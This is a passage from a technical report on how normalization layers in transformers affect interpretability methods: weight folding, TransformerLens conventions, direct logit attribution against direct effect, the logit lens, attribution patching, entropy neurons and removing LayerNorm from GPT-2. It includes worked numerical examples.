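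The stored gain may not be the actual gain. According to Modular's *rms_norm* documentation, users should add 1 to the stored weights for Gemma-style normalization. A stored value of 0.2 then means a gain of 1.2, and folding in 0.2 would shrink the coordinate to a sixth of its proper size. Resetting the gain after folding can also go wrong. vLLM's *llmcompressor.modeling* sets the stored gain to 1 after folding it into the next matrices. In code that adds 1, the stored value should be reset to 0, because a 1 would double every input to those matrices.

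Definitions of RMSNorm also differ by a constant factor. Ashkboos and colleagues divide by the vector's length, so their normalized vectors have length 1 instead of √d, and they write the factor √d separately. In four dimensions, omitting that factor would halve the normalized vector.

Normalizations in other places are harder to fold. In Gemma 2, a block's output passes through a normalization with its own gain before it joins the stream. This gain can't be folded into later matrices, because they read the whole sum, including contributions that the gain doesn't scale. It can't be folded into the block's writing weights either, because they come before the division. For a raw output of (1, 1, 1, 1) and a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1), RMSNorm should write (2, 1, 1, 1), but multiplying the writing weights by the gain instead would produce (1.51, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76). A researcher can still fold Gemma's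 input normalizations but has to keep the output ones. For OLMo 2, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows that the library turns off both folding and centering of the writing weights, because it treats the model as post-norm.

If a model normalizes queries and keys, their gains are similarly hard to fold, because the next operation is a dot product between the two rather than multiplication by a fixed matrix. The two gains could be merged into one if the dot product came immediately after, but many models first rotate pairs of coordinates according to the token's position, which generally prevents this. Code that folds every normalization it finds would break such models, and the error would first appear in the attention scores.

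Step 5 fails if a model applies a softcap, which squeezes each logit into a fixed range. Suppose the softcap replaces each logit z with 10 · tanh(z/10). Logits of 9 and 7 are then 1.12 apart after the softcap. If centering first turns them into 1 and −1, they are 1.99 apart after it, so the probabilities change. TransformerLens skips this step for models with a softcap.

### Testing the result

Running the original and folded models on the same tokens and comparing their logits at every position tests for all these errors. The logits should be equal within floating-point error unless step 5 was applied, in which case all the logits at a given position should differ by the same constant, leaving the probabilities equal. Comparing only the top predicted token can miss small errors, which rarely change it.

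Repeating the comparison at higher precision separates rounding from mistakes in the algebra, because rounding differences shrink while a wrong gain or an unjustified centering leaves the same discrepancy. If the test fails, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing* module can be used to find the responsible step. It runs each processing step alone and then in combination.

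Mixture-of-experts models need extra care because they send each token to a few of several alternative MLPs, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token goes to, and this can change the output much more than the rounding itself. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logits of Mixtral in half precision differed from the default model's with a standard deviation of about 0.002, and recommends higher precision or no weight processing. The library does not fold gains in these models, although folding would be mathematically valid if the gain were multiplied into every expert and the matrix that selects among them.

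### Two conventions in TransformerLens

TransformerLens's older class, HookedTransformer, folds the normalizations, centers the writing weights and centers the unembedding by default. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, which by default keeps the raw weights from Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but the project intends to remove it in the next major version.

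According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the user has to call enable_compatibility_mode() after loading to get the old processing. Someone who updates only the loading line of an old script will get different activations from the same model. enable_compatibility_mode() changes the weights in place, and the user can undo this only by loading the model again.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed weights for attributing logits to components and the raw weights for matching Hugging Face's logits. It recommends the raw weights because folding changes the weights, but it also describes folding as mathematically equivalent. Apart from rounding, a supported LayerNorm model's logits differ from Hugging Face's because the unembedding is centered, a step users can switch off separately.

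Vectors from the two conventions are not interchangeable, even for the same token and neuron. In the worked example, they are:

| Quantity | Raw weights | Folded and centered | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | (9, 3, 3, 1) | (5, −1, −1, −3) | 0.60 |
| Normalization output | (4.33, −0.33, −0.33, 0) | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) | 0.85 |
| Neuron's reading weights | (3, 1, 2, −1) | (4, −1, 0, −3) | 0.71 |

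Combining the original LayerNorm's output with the folded weights and bias counts the gain and the LayerNorm bias twice. The neuron's input would be 20.67 instead of 13. Similarities between tokens also change, because the processed model's residual vectors are already centered across coordinates. A published cosine, classifier or steering direction therefore needs a note of which weights it came from.

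Subtracting a raw residual vector's mean centers it. Recovering the raw vector requires running the original model, because the centered vector no longer contains the mean. Unembedding vectors must be multiplied by the final gain, and TransformerLens warns that the directions it returns for output tokens can be misleading without folding. Even with folding, a token's scale determines how strongly such a direction affects its logits.

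Although the original and converted models compute the same function before any edits, a direction taken from the original can also behave differently when added to the converted one. Adding (2, 2, 2, 2) to the residual vector has no effect in the original LayerNorm model. If the converted model uses plain RMSNorm, the addition turns (5, −1, −1, −3) into (7, 1, 1, −1) and raises the scale to 3.61, so the neuron's dot product falls from 10 to 8.32. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a fine-tuning update to the writing weights along the all-ones direction likewise does nothing in the original model but changes the output of every later RMSNorm in the converted one. TransformerLens avoids this problem for LayerNorm models because its folded normalization still subtracts the mean.

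## Attributing an output to components through the final normalization

To find out why a model predicted a token, researchers often split the token's logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream, such as the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP blocks. Centering, the gain and the unembedding are linear, so a researcher can apply them to each component's output separately and add up the results. Dividing by the scale is not linear, because the scale depends on all the components together. The usual shortcut is to freeze the scale, treating it as a constant taken from the original run.

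### Attribution and effect

Let x be the centered residual vector before the final normalization and s its scale. Let w be a token's unembedding vector after folding, so that the gain and the centering are already in it. The token's logit is then w·x/s plus a constant from the biases. For a component that wrote the centered vector c, there are two natural measures:

Direct logit attribution: DLA(c) = w·c / s

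Direct effect: DE(c) = w·x / s − w·(x − c) / s′

Here s′ is the scale of x − c. The direct effect is the change in the logit when a researcher removes c just before the final normalization and recomputes the normalization. Direct logit attribution estimates this effect with the scale frozen at s.

Suppose two components write a = (3, 3, −3, −3) and b = (4, −4, 4, −4), and w is (½, ½, −½, −½). Their sum is (7, −1, 1, −7), which has a scale of 5. Its dot product with w is 6, so the logit is 1.2.

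| Component | Dot product with w | Direct logit attribution | Logit without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 |

Direct logit attribution assigns b a contribution of zero because b is perpendicular to w. But b still lowers the logit by making the vector longer. Removing b reduces the scale from 5 to 3 and raises the logit to 2.

Attributions add up to the logit (1.2 + 0), so a researcher can use them to divide it among components. Direct effects add up to 0.4 here, but each one correctly predicts the result of an edit. It is a mistake to use an attribution for this purpose. If a researcher halves a, the logit calculated with the frozen scale is 0.6, but the actual scale falls to 4.27 and the logit is 3/4.27 = 0.70.

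A short calculation gives the size of the error. Write z for the logit without the constant. Removing c leaves a dot product of s · (z − DLA(c)), and dividing this by the new scale gives the new logit. Therefore

DE(c) = DLA(c) − (s/s′ − 1) · (z − DLA(c))

The error is the remaining logit times its relative rise, s/s′ − 1. For b this is 1.2 × ⅔ = 0.8. Removing a also changes the scale, but the error is zero because nothing else contributes to the logit.

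An easy mistake in implementing direct logit attribution is to apply the full LayerNorm to each component's output separately, which gives each its own scale. In the example, a would then receive 2 instead of 1.2. If a were the sum of two equal halves, each half would receive 2, for a total of 4.

The other mistake is to leave out the constant from the biases, which can be large. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a task in which GPT-2 Small must choose between the names John and Mary. The final LayerNorm's bias alone favors John by about 1 logit, while the total difference between the two names is about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped cancels this constant.

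### The error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues compared attribution with direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and the logit of the correct next token. They calculated the error as the average absolute difference between the two measures, divided by the average absolute direct effect. In the two-component example, this error is 0.4/1 = 40%. In GPT-2 Small, it was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30–66%. In a control model fine-tuned without removing any normalization, it was 58% (39–75%).

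In the version without normalization, the error was necessarily exactly zero, because a constant divisor makes the two formulas identical. With a constant scale of 5, removing b would leave the logit at 1.2.

Removing one of the model's 144 heads usually changes the scale only slightly. The 49% error arises because that change multiplies the whole remaining logit, while a typical head's own attribution is small. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, often treat an attribution above 1 as significant and report that attributions rarely reach 4, while two tokens' logits can differ by about 10. If removing a head makes s/s′ equal to 1.02, a difference of 10 logits grows by 0.2, so the error for a head with an attribution of 0.2 is as large as the attribution itself.

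The percentage also depends on which logit one measures. Suppose a token's logit is −30 and the average over the vocabulary is −40. If all logits grow by 2% in magnitude, this token's logit falls by 0.6 but rises by 0.2 relative to the average, and only the relative change affects the probabilities. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit first, but Baroni and colleagues' formula does not, so the 49% figure may not hold for centered logits or for differences between two tokens.

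### Self-repair through the scale

Removing a component often lowers the correct token's logit by less than the component's attribution, an effect researchers call self-repair. Later heads and MLP blocks can contribute to it by changing their outputs after the removal. Rushing and Nanda found that the scale in the final normalization also contributes, even when no later component changes its output.

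The example shows how. Suppose a head wrote half of a, which has an attribution of 0.6. Without that half, the logit falls from 1.2 to 0.70, a loss of only 0.50. Rushing and Nanda split such a change into two terms:

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · z + (s/s′) · (change in the head's attribution)

Here s/s′ is 1.17, so the terms are +0.20 and −0.70. The first is the amplification of the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the smaller scale also amplifies. Together they leave 0.10 of self-repair. (Rushing and Nanda use "direct effect" for the frozen-scale quantity that this report calls direct logit attribution.)

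Their main experiments replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, a method called resample ablation. They ran Pythia-1B and other models on text from The Pile, a large training dataset. Self-repair occurred in many later heads across model families. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and the logit sometimes rose after the ablation.

The clearest evidence for the role of the scale comes from the last layer of the Pythia models. Attention and MLP blocks in the same layer run in parallel, so the MLP doesn't read the heads' output. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a last-layer head, so any self-repair must come from the scale. For one such head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda selected the 2% of tokens with the highest attribution. The scale fell on 90.7% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from other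 text, on 98.8% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

They suggest that the scale falls because components that promote the same token write in similar directions. A head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream makes the vector longer, so removing it makes the vector shorter. Output from unrelated text is unlikely to align with the stream like this. Selecting tokens with a high attribution strengthens the pattern, because other components are probably promoting the correct token too.

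The share of self-repair that comes from the scale is less certain. Rushing and Nanda report that the scale compensates for about 30% of a head's attribution on average across many layers, again for the top 2% of tokens. But they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average. If the compensation exceeded 100% for three tokens in ten and was negative for the other seven, the capped average would also be 30%. Elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair. For a head with an attribution of 1 and self-repair of 0.5, the scale would contribute 0.3 under the first description and 0.15 under the second. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement.

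Later components can also change their outputs when a head is ablated. Some MLP neurons, for example, normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is missing. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a head is unimportant, and a large attribution doesn't show that the model depends on it.

### Splitting a change between two inputs

So far the comparison has been between one input with and without a component. Researchers also want to know why a logit differs between two inputs, and there the scale can change for reasons unrelated to any intervention. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, separate the effect of what the components wrote from the effect of the scale. Their procedure works for any pre-norm model:

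1. Choose a logit difference between two tokens and subtract the constant that comes from the final LayerNorm's bias.
2. For each input, compute the numerator N, which is the dot product of w with the centered residual vector, and the scale s. Here w is the difference between the two folded unembedding vectors.
3. Divide N for the second input by N for the first. This is the written factor.
4. Divide the first input's scale by the second's. This is the scale factor. The two factors multiply to the total change.

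If w in the example is such a difference, the first input has N = 6, s = 5 and a logit difference of 6/5 = 1.2. In a second input, one component writes (4, 4, −4, −4) and the other writes nothing, so N = 8, s = 4 and the logit difference is 2. The written factor is 8/6 = 1.33 and the scale factor is 5/4 = 1.25. Their product, 1.67, equals the ratio of the two logit differences, 2/1.2. With the scale frozen at 5, the predicted logit difference for the second input would be 8/5 = 1.6.

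The factors are hard to interpret when N is close to zero or has different signs for the two inputs. A researcher can decompose the difference between the two outputs instead of their ratio, but the result depends on whether N or the scale is changed first. Changing N first attributes 0.4 of the 0.8 increase to N and 0.4 to the scale, while changing the scale first attributes 0.5 to N and 0.3 to the scale.

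Mohammadpour and Franke used the procedure on 45 tiny transformers of width 16. In their data, a "parent" token takes one of two values, and each of two "child" tokens matches it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If the probability is 0.8, an ideal predictor that has seen one child assigns log-odds of 1.39 (the logarithm of 0.8/0.2) to the parent value that matches it. If the second child has the same value, the log-odds double to 2.77.

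The models came close to this doubling, although the stream contained almost the same evidence in both cases. Their attention roughly averages the two children, so a second child that agrees doesn't increase the part of the vector that favors one parent value. But averaging shortens another part, which records the kinds of token that have appeared. The final normalization therefore divides by a smaller scale, which accounts for most of the increase in the log-odds. Frozen-scale attributions alone would have missed this effect.

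A further step shows why the scale changed. The squared scale is the sum of the variances of the components' outputs across coordinates, plus twice the covariance of every pair (and ε):

s² = Σ var(c) + 2 Σ cov(c, c′) + ε

For a and b, the variances are 9 and 16 and the covariance is zero, so the formula gives 25. Mohammadpour and Franke used this formula to examine combinations of children after which the models had never learned to predict the parent. In those cases, the squared scale fell by only 67% of the usual amount, and the log-odds did not quite double. The variances were close to their usual values and the smaller drop came from the covariances, so the components wrote vectors of about the usual lengths but aligned them differently.

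They also divided the increase in log-odds among the components. Each component's contribution in that calculation uses the scale of its own input. A component that writes the same vector both times therefore receives part of the increase if the scale falls. To find out which components changed what they wrote, a researcher should compare their contributions to N.

### The logit lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 to show how a prediction develops through the layers. The method takes the residual vector at an earlier layer, applies the final normalization with its gain and bias, and multiplies by the unembedding. It usually computes the normalization scale from that earlier vector, so the result is what the model would output if all later blocks added nothing.

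If a is everything in the stream before the last block and b is that block's output, the lens gives a logit of 2 before the block and 1.2 after it. Because b is perpendicular to w, the fall comes entirely from the larger scale. In general, the change in lens logit across the last block, here −0.8, is exactly that block's direct effect. For an earlier block, the change is the effect the block would have if the model ended there.

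The lens also does not show how much evidence has accumulated. If an early layer contained only (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3), one tenth of a, the lens would again give 2, because it measures how much the vector's direction favors a token. A confident prediction from an early layer can therefore come from a small vector that later blocks easily outweigh.

Using the final scale at every layer avoids this and makes the readings add up like attributions. In the example, the reading is then 1.2 both before and after b. But early readings become almost uninformative, because residual vectors grow so much through the layers. Adler and colleagues' token averages in GPT-2 were roughly 100 times longer at the end than at the start. With the final scale, the first layer's logits would be about a hundredth of their usual lens values, and its predictions would be nearly uniform.

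With either scale, using the lens assumes that the final gain suits the earlier vector. Suppose that vector normalizes to (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and the final gain is (0.1, 1, 1, 1). The lens reduces the first coordinate to 0.17, smaller in magnitude than the others. If the next block's gain is 1 throughout, the first coordinate stays at 1.73 and is the largest in that block's input. A token missing from the lens's output may therefore still be present in the vector in a form that later components use.

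Very large activations cause a related problem. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues observed that an attention head in layer 3 increases the length of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600. If nearly all of that growth is in directions that barely affect the logits, the final normalization shrinks the lens logits at that position to about a seventh of their previous size, even if the rest of the vector is unchanged.

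The logit lens also assumes that earlier layers represent predictions in the same directions as the last layer. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) relaxes this assumption by learning a correction for each layer. It still applies the final normalization, so researchers comparing layers with either lens should plot the normalization scale alongside the logits.

### Attribution patching

Direct effects leave out everything a component does through later components, but activation patching includes it. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. In the task with John and Mary, the prompts might differ only in who gives the bag, and therefore in who receives it. If copying a head's output switches the model's answer, the head carries information that matters for the choice.

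This requires a separate run for each activation. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated change = (activation from the other run − original activation) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the chosen output changes with each coordinate of the activation. Nanda estimates that, for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, using the gradient is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

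Because of the normalization, the logit's gradient has no component along the residual vector, as the Jacobian derived earlier shows. In the example, the gradient at a + b is (0.016, 0.112, −0.112, −0.016), and its dot product with a + b is zero. The next table compares the exact change in the logit with the estimates from the gradient and from a frozen scale.

| Change to a + b | Exact | Frozen scale | Gradient |
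|---|---|---|---|
| Remove b | +0.80 | 0 | +0.77 |
| Halve a | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.38 |
| Remove a | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.77 |
| Double the whole vector | 0 | +1.20 | 0 |
| Reverse the whole vector | −2.40 | −2.40 | 0 |

Patching the whole residual vector can make the estimate wrong, as the last row shows. The replacement reverses the logit's sign, but the estimate is zero because the change lies entirely along the original vector.

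Nanda warned about this after testing attribution patching on GPT-2 Small. The method approximated activation patching well for the outputs of individual heads and most layers, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. He had expected it to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the final layer, where little computation remains, and blamed LayerNorm for the failure. He argued that the approximation should be better for small patches, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. This argument is weaker for heads that promote the same token as the rest of the stream, since Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that the outputs of these heads tend to align with the stream.

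Nanda proposed treating the scales as constants when computing the gradient, provided the model doesn't use the normalization to compute something. The table shows why the condition matters. Freezing the scales corrects the predictions for removing a and for reversing the vector, but makes the predictions for removing b and for doubling the vector much worse.

Removing normalization did not clearly improve attribution patching, which suggests that normalization is not the main source of its error. Baroni and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small without normalization to the fine-tuned control on 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary type, patching the residual stream before each block. They summed the absolute errors over all token positions in each layer. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

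This is good evidence that other nonlinear steps limit the method on this task, but it doesn't show that normalization causes no error. At least one attention block and one MLP block always followed the patch, and their errors may have been large enough to hide any improvement. Patching just before the unembedding would have made the estimate exact for the model without normalization. The retrained model may also be more nonlinear elsewhere than the original.

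Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two other sources of error, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 6, which gives the first an attention weight of 0.998. If a patch changes the difference to −6, the weight falls to 0.002, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that it predicts a fall of only 0.03. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps that follow.

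The other source is cancellation. If a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later components, its total effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect part by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01, so the component appears irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. They still recommend using attribution patching only to choose candidates, then checking the highest-ranked ones with activation patching.

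### When a frozen scale is safe

For the final normalization, the best check is to compute the direct effect. This needs only the final residual vector and the component's output, so the model doesn't have to run again. Attributions are still useful for dividing a logit among components, and reporting both measures shows whether a component's share of the logit also predicts the effect of removing it.

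The size of the component gives a quicker check. Let q be its squared length divided by that of the whole centered vector, and let p be its dot product with the whole vector divided by the same number. The values of p for all components add up to 1, so p is a component's share of the squared norm. Ignoring ε, removing the component changes the scale by the factor

s′/s = √(1 − 2p + q)

For b, both p and q are 0.64, and the factor is √0.36 = 0.6, as before. p and q are equal when a component is perpendicular to the sum of the others. Otherwise, q alone can be misleading. Each component in the next table is a tenth as long as the whole vector, so q is always 0.01.

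| Direction of the component | p | Change in the remaining logit |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the sum of the others | 0.01 | +0.5% |
| Same as the whole vector | 0.10 | +11% |
| Opposite to the whole vector | −0.10 | −9% |

Whether such a change matters depends on the logits. If a component has an attribution of 1 and the others contribute 10, the others' contribution can change by at most 1% before the error exceeds 10% of the attribution. Of the three components, only the perpendicular one stays within this limit. If the attribution is 4 and the others contribute 6, the limit is 6.7%. These calculations should use the difference between two tokens' logits, or logits with the vocabulary average subtracted.

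A researcher who removes several components should test them as a group. If ten components each point in the same direction as the whole vector and have a twentieth of its length, removing one raises the remaining components' contribution to the logit by about 5%. Removing all ten halves the normalization scale and doubles the contribution of the components that remain.

Comparing attributions between prompts also requires checking the scales. If the scale is 5 for one prompt and 4 for another, a head that writes the same vector in both has a 25% larger attribution in the second. Comparing w·c before dividing by the scale shows whether the head's own output changed.

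Ablating a component in an earlier layer also changes the scales of all the normalizations between it and the final one. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing these scales during the ablation or not replacing the component's output with zeros, since zeroing tends to change the length of the residual vector most. Running the ablation once with frozen scales and once with recomputed ones shows how much the choice matters. If the two results are close, freezing is safe for that component on those prompts.

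## Testing whether a model computes with its normalization

Normalization may only serve to keep each block's inputs in a range the block handles well, in which case dividing by a constant would work equally well. Or it may be part of the model's algorithm, so that the output depends on how the scale differs between tokens or inputs. Researchers often freeze the scale when interpreting a model, which removes anything the model computes with it. Neighbouring weights could also perform the mean subtraction, so any advantage of a separate subtraction step must come from making something easier to learn.

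### What a division can compute

A stack of matrices with nothing between them is equivalent to a single matrix, so a neural network needs a nonlinear step somewhere. Dividing by the scale can be that step. Take the residual vector (t, −t, 1, −1), where t might record how positive a review is and the last two coordinates are the same for every token. LayerNorm without gain and bias gives:

| t | First normalized coordinate | Third normalized coordinate |
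|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1.39 | 0.28 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.28 |

The first coordinate levels off at both ends, so it approximates the sign of t. The third is the same for t and −t and separates neutral reviews from strongly positive or negative ones. No matrix can compute either function, because multiplying this vector by a matrix gives only straight-line functions of t.

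Several such layers can produce complicated boundaries. For example, a network with three units per layer, and this division as its only nonlinearity, can learn to separate two interleaved spirals. Baroni and colleagues mention toy models of this kind as a reason to ask what normalization does in language models. But a language model also has thousands of neurons in each MLP block, and a normalization gives it only one divisor per token.

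### Centered keys of equal length

Brody and colleagues asked what LayerNorm's two steps do for the attention block that follows. If we multiply a token's query by the key matrix, we get a combined query whose dot product with another token's normalized vector is the attention score.

Centering makes it easy to attend to all tokens equally. For example, (3, 3, 1, 1) and (−1, −3, −1, −3) normalize to (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the combined query (1, 1, 1, 1) gives both a score of 0. It does so for every possible token, so the head takes a plain average. Under RMSNorm, the same query gives these two tokens scores of 3.58 and −3.58, and the first receives over 99.9% of the attention. (With a gain, the query has to point along 1/g instead. A bias adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't affect the attention weights.)

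To test whether models use LayerNorm's mean subtraction, Brody and colleagues chose a task that plain averaging solves. The model reads a sequence such as a, a, b, b, b, c, c and must output its most frequent token at every position. They trained a one-layer transformer of width 8 with a single head, ten times with full LayerNorm and ten times with the mean subtraction removed. In the models with full LayerNorm, the queries gradually turned toward the all-ones direction. The models without mean subtraction also learned the task but needed three times as many steps.

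The difference is in how fast the models learn. A combined query of zero gives equal scores under any normalization, so the models without mean subtraction could also produce equal scores. Brody and colleagues saw less of the effect in larger models, and they suspect that those models have other ways to find a solution.

Division by the scale can let an attention head select a token that no query could select otherwise. Suppose three tokens have the centered vectors (4, −4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, −4) and (2, −2, 2, −2). The third is the average of the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs, and no query can make it the highest. After division, the vectors are (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The query (1, −1, 1, −1) now gives scores of 2.83, 2.83 and 4, so the head can select the third token. In general, a point on a sphere has a higher dot product with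 itself than with any other point on the sphere.

Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model of width 8 on Wikipedia, with and without layer normalization's division. In the model without it, 51% of the keys in the first layer and 32–37% in the others could not be selected by any query. The model with the division had no such keys and reached lower losses.

They expect this benefit to fade in wide models too. A key is unselectable only if it lies in the convex hull of the other keys, which will rarely happen with 1,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. The guarantee itself may also fail in ordinary models, because an attention head usually reads the stream through a matrix with far fewer than d outputs, and projecting a sphere to fewer dimensions fills its interior. For example, a head that reads only the first coordinate of the three normalized vectors receives 1.41, 0 and 1, and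 again cannot select the third, because its value lies between the other two.

### Counting with an angle

*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attention layer can store a count in a vector's direction rather than in its length, which normalization discards.

Their model has to count the spaces in a text of at most L characters. It has one attention head, a boundary token at the end, and no MLP or residual connection. The construction works as follows:

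1. All letters share an embedding in the all-ones direction, so centering removes them.
2. The boundary token contributes a fixed vector A, and each space adds the same vector C, perpendicular to A.
3. Softmax attention divides the sum by the total attention weight, which grows with the length of the text. The normalization cancels this factor, so only the direction of A + nC remains, where n is the number of spaces.
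4. The angle between this direction and A is arctan(ωn), where ω is the length of C divided by that of A. A fixed vector w reads the count from it.

Let A = (10, 10, −10, −10) and C = (1, −1, 1, −1), so ω is 0.1, and let w = (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, −2.5). For one space, the sum is (11, 9, −9, −11), and its normalized vector has a dot product of 0.995 with w. In general the reading is n/√(1 + ω²n²):

| Spaces | Reading with ω = 0.1 | Reading with ω = 0.01 |
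|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 4.99 |
| 21 | 9.03 | 20.55 |
| 22 | 9.10 | 21.49 |

With ω = 0.1, rounding gives the right count up to 4. A smaller ω keeps the counts on a short, nearly straight part of the arc and extends the range to 21. But it also puts the counts closer together, so w needs a length of 50 instead of 5.

Shaffy and colleagues prove how long the longest trainable vector must be for correct counting up to L. The table shows how that length grows if L becomes ten times as large, for softmax attention at a fixed width:

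| Normalization | Growth | Factor for ten times the range |
|---|---|---|
| After attention, with gain and bias | L^(3/4) | 5.6 |
| None | L | 10 |
| Before attention, with gain and bias | L | 10 |
| After attention, without gain | L^(3/2) | 32 |
| Before attention, without gain | impossible beyond a certain L | none |

The gain makes such a difference because it multiplies w, so two short vectors can replace one long one. A w of (25, −25, 25, −25) has length 50, but a gain of (5, 5, 5, 5) and a w of (5, −5, 5, −5) give the same product, and each has length 10. The last row arises because normalizing the embeddings limits the attention scores, which in turn limits L. The limit on L grows roughly like e^√d, and learned query and key matrices remove it.

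These results concern which parameters exist, and training found them only in part. Shaffy and colleagues trained models of width 16 with normalization after attention and no gain, and the models learned to pack 1,001 counts into an arc of 0.0002 radians. When the team capped the length of every vector, the largest correct count grew with the cap at nearly the predicted rates, both without normalization and with normalization after attention but no gain. Adding a gain made the largest correct count at least ten times as high for caps of 100 or more, but it grew more slowly with the cap than predicted. At a cap of 3,000, the models with a gain counted to 10,000, although parameters that count to 86,535 exist.

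Other results on such tasks are mixed. Shaffy and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a small network counted beyond its training lengths only without normalization and softmax. They also cite a 2022 construction that decides whether a text has an odd number of 1s. Its output signal weakens as the text gets longer, and normalization restores it to full strength. By contrast, the tiny transformers of Mohammadpour and Franke, in which a smaller scale accounted for most of an increase in log-odds, learned to use normalization during training.

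### Entropy neurons

The best evidence that full-size language models compute with the scale comes from a few neurons in the last MLP block. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) calls them entropy neurons, because they change how spread out the predicted probabilities are while hardly changing which token is most likely.

An entropy neuron writes a long vector into what the paper calls the effective null space, the directions that the unembedding matrix stretches least. The matrix stretches these directions much less than others, though it usually maps none of them exactly to zero because there are far more tokens than coordinates. The neuron's output therefore makes the residual vector longer but leaves its dot products with the unembedding vectors almost unchanged. The final normalization then divides by a larger scale, which moves all logits closer together.

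Suppose the vector before the final normalization is (3, 3, −3, −3), and the vocabulary has three tokens with folded unembedding vectors (½, ½, −½, −½), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (−½, −½, ½, ½). An entropy neuron then adds (4, −4, 4, −4), which is perpendicular to all three.

| | Scale | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 3 | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
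| With the neuron | 5 | 1.2, 0, −1.2 | 0.72, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.75 |

If the scale were frozen at 3, the neuron would have no effect. When the scale can change, the neuron's effect also depends on the rest of the stream. If the stream already contained (−4, 4, −4, 4), the same neuron would cancel it, reduce the scale and make the prediction more confident.

To find such neurons, a researcher can first measure what share of a neuron's writing weights lies in the effective null space. An ablation then tests whether the neuron acts through the scale. The researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a dataset, once while recomputing the final scale and once while freezing it. If T is the effect on the output with the recomputed scale and F the effect with the frozen one, the share that passes through the normalization is

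1 − F/T

For the neuron in the example, F is 0, so the share is 1. For a neuron that promotes one token without changing the scale, F equals T and the share is 0. The share is more useful than the difference T − F, which can also be large for a neuron with large weights and a large effect on one token. The share is unreliable when T is close to zero, and it can be negative if the change in scale opposes the neuron's other effect.

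In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the largest share of their weights in the effective null space also acted most strongly through the normalization. Llama 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, has a similar distinct group of neurons in its last layer, so the mechanism doesn't depend on mean subtraction.

### Removing the division from GPT-2

If models compute with the scale, replacing it with a constant should damage them. Baroni and colleagues tried this with all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each scale with its average over many tokens and left the mean subtraction, gain and bias in place. They went layer by layer through the normalizations before the MLP blocks, then through those for the queries and keys, then through those for the values, and ended with the final normalization.

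Each removal made the loss jump, and a few training steps brought it down again before the next removal. The process took 300 steps for GPT-2 Small, on about 157 million tokens, and 800 for GPT-2 XL. Training included a penalty for differences in scale between tokens, because an earlier version without it worked only for GPT-2 Small. Some runs still failed, and their losses never recovered.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) later repeated the experiment with a more gradual method. The method blends two versions of every normalization, one with the true scale and one with a constant one, and shifts the weight from the first to the second during training, so that all the normalizations can be removed together. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, the web text used for retraining, and the increases over a control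 model that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training.

| GPT-2 model | Loss with LayerNorm | Removed one by one | Removed together | Together, but final one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | +0.067 | +0.056 | +0.046 |
| Medium | 2.739 | +0.025 | +0.033 | +0.016 |
| Large | 2.624 | +0.014 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| XL | 2.480 | +0.025 | +0.051 | +0.035 |

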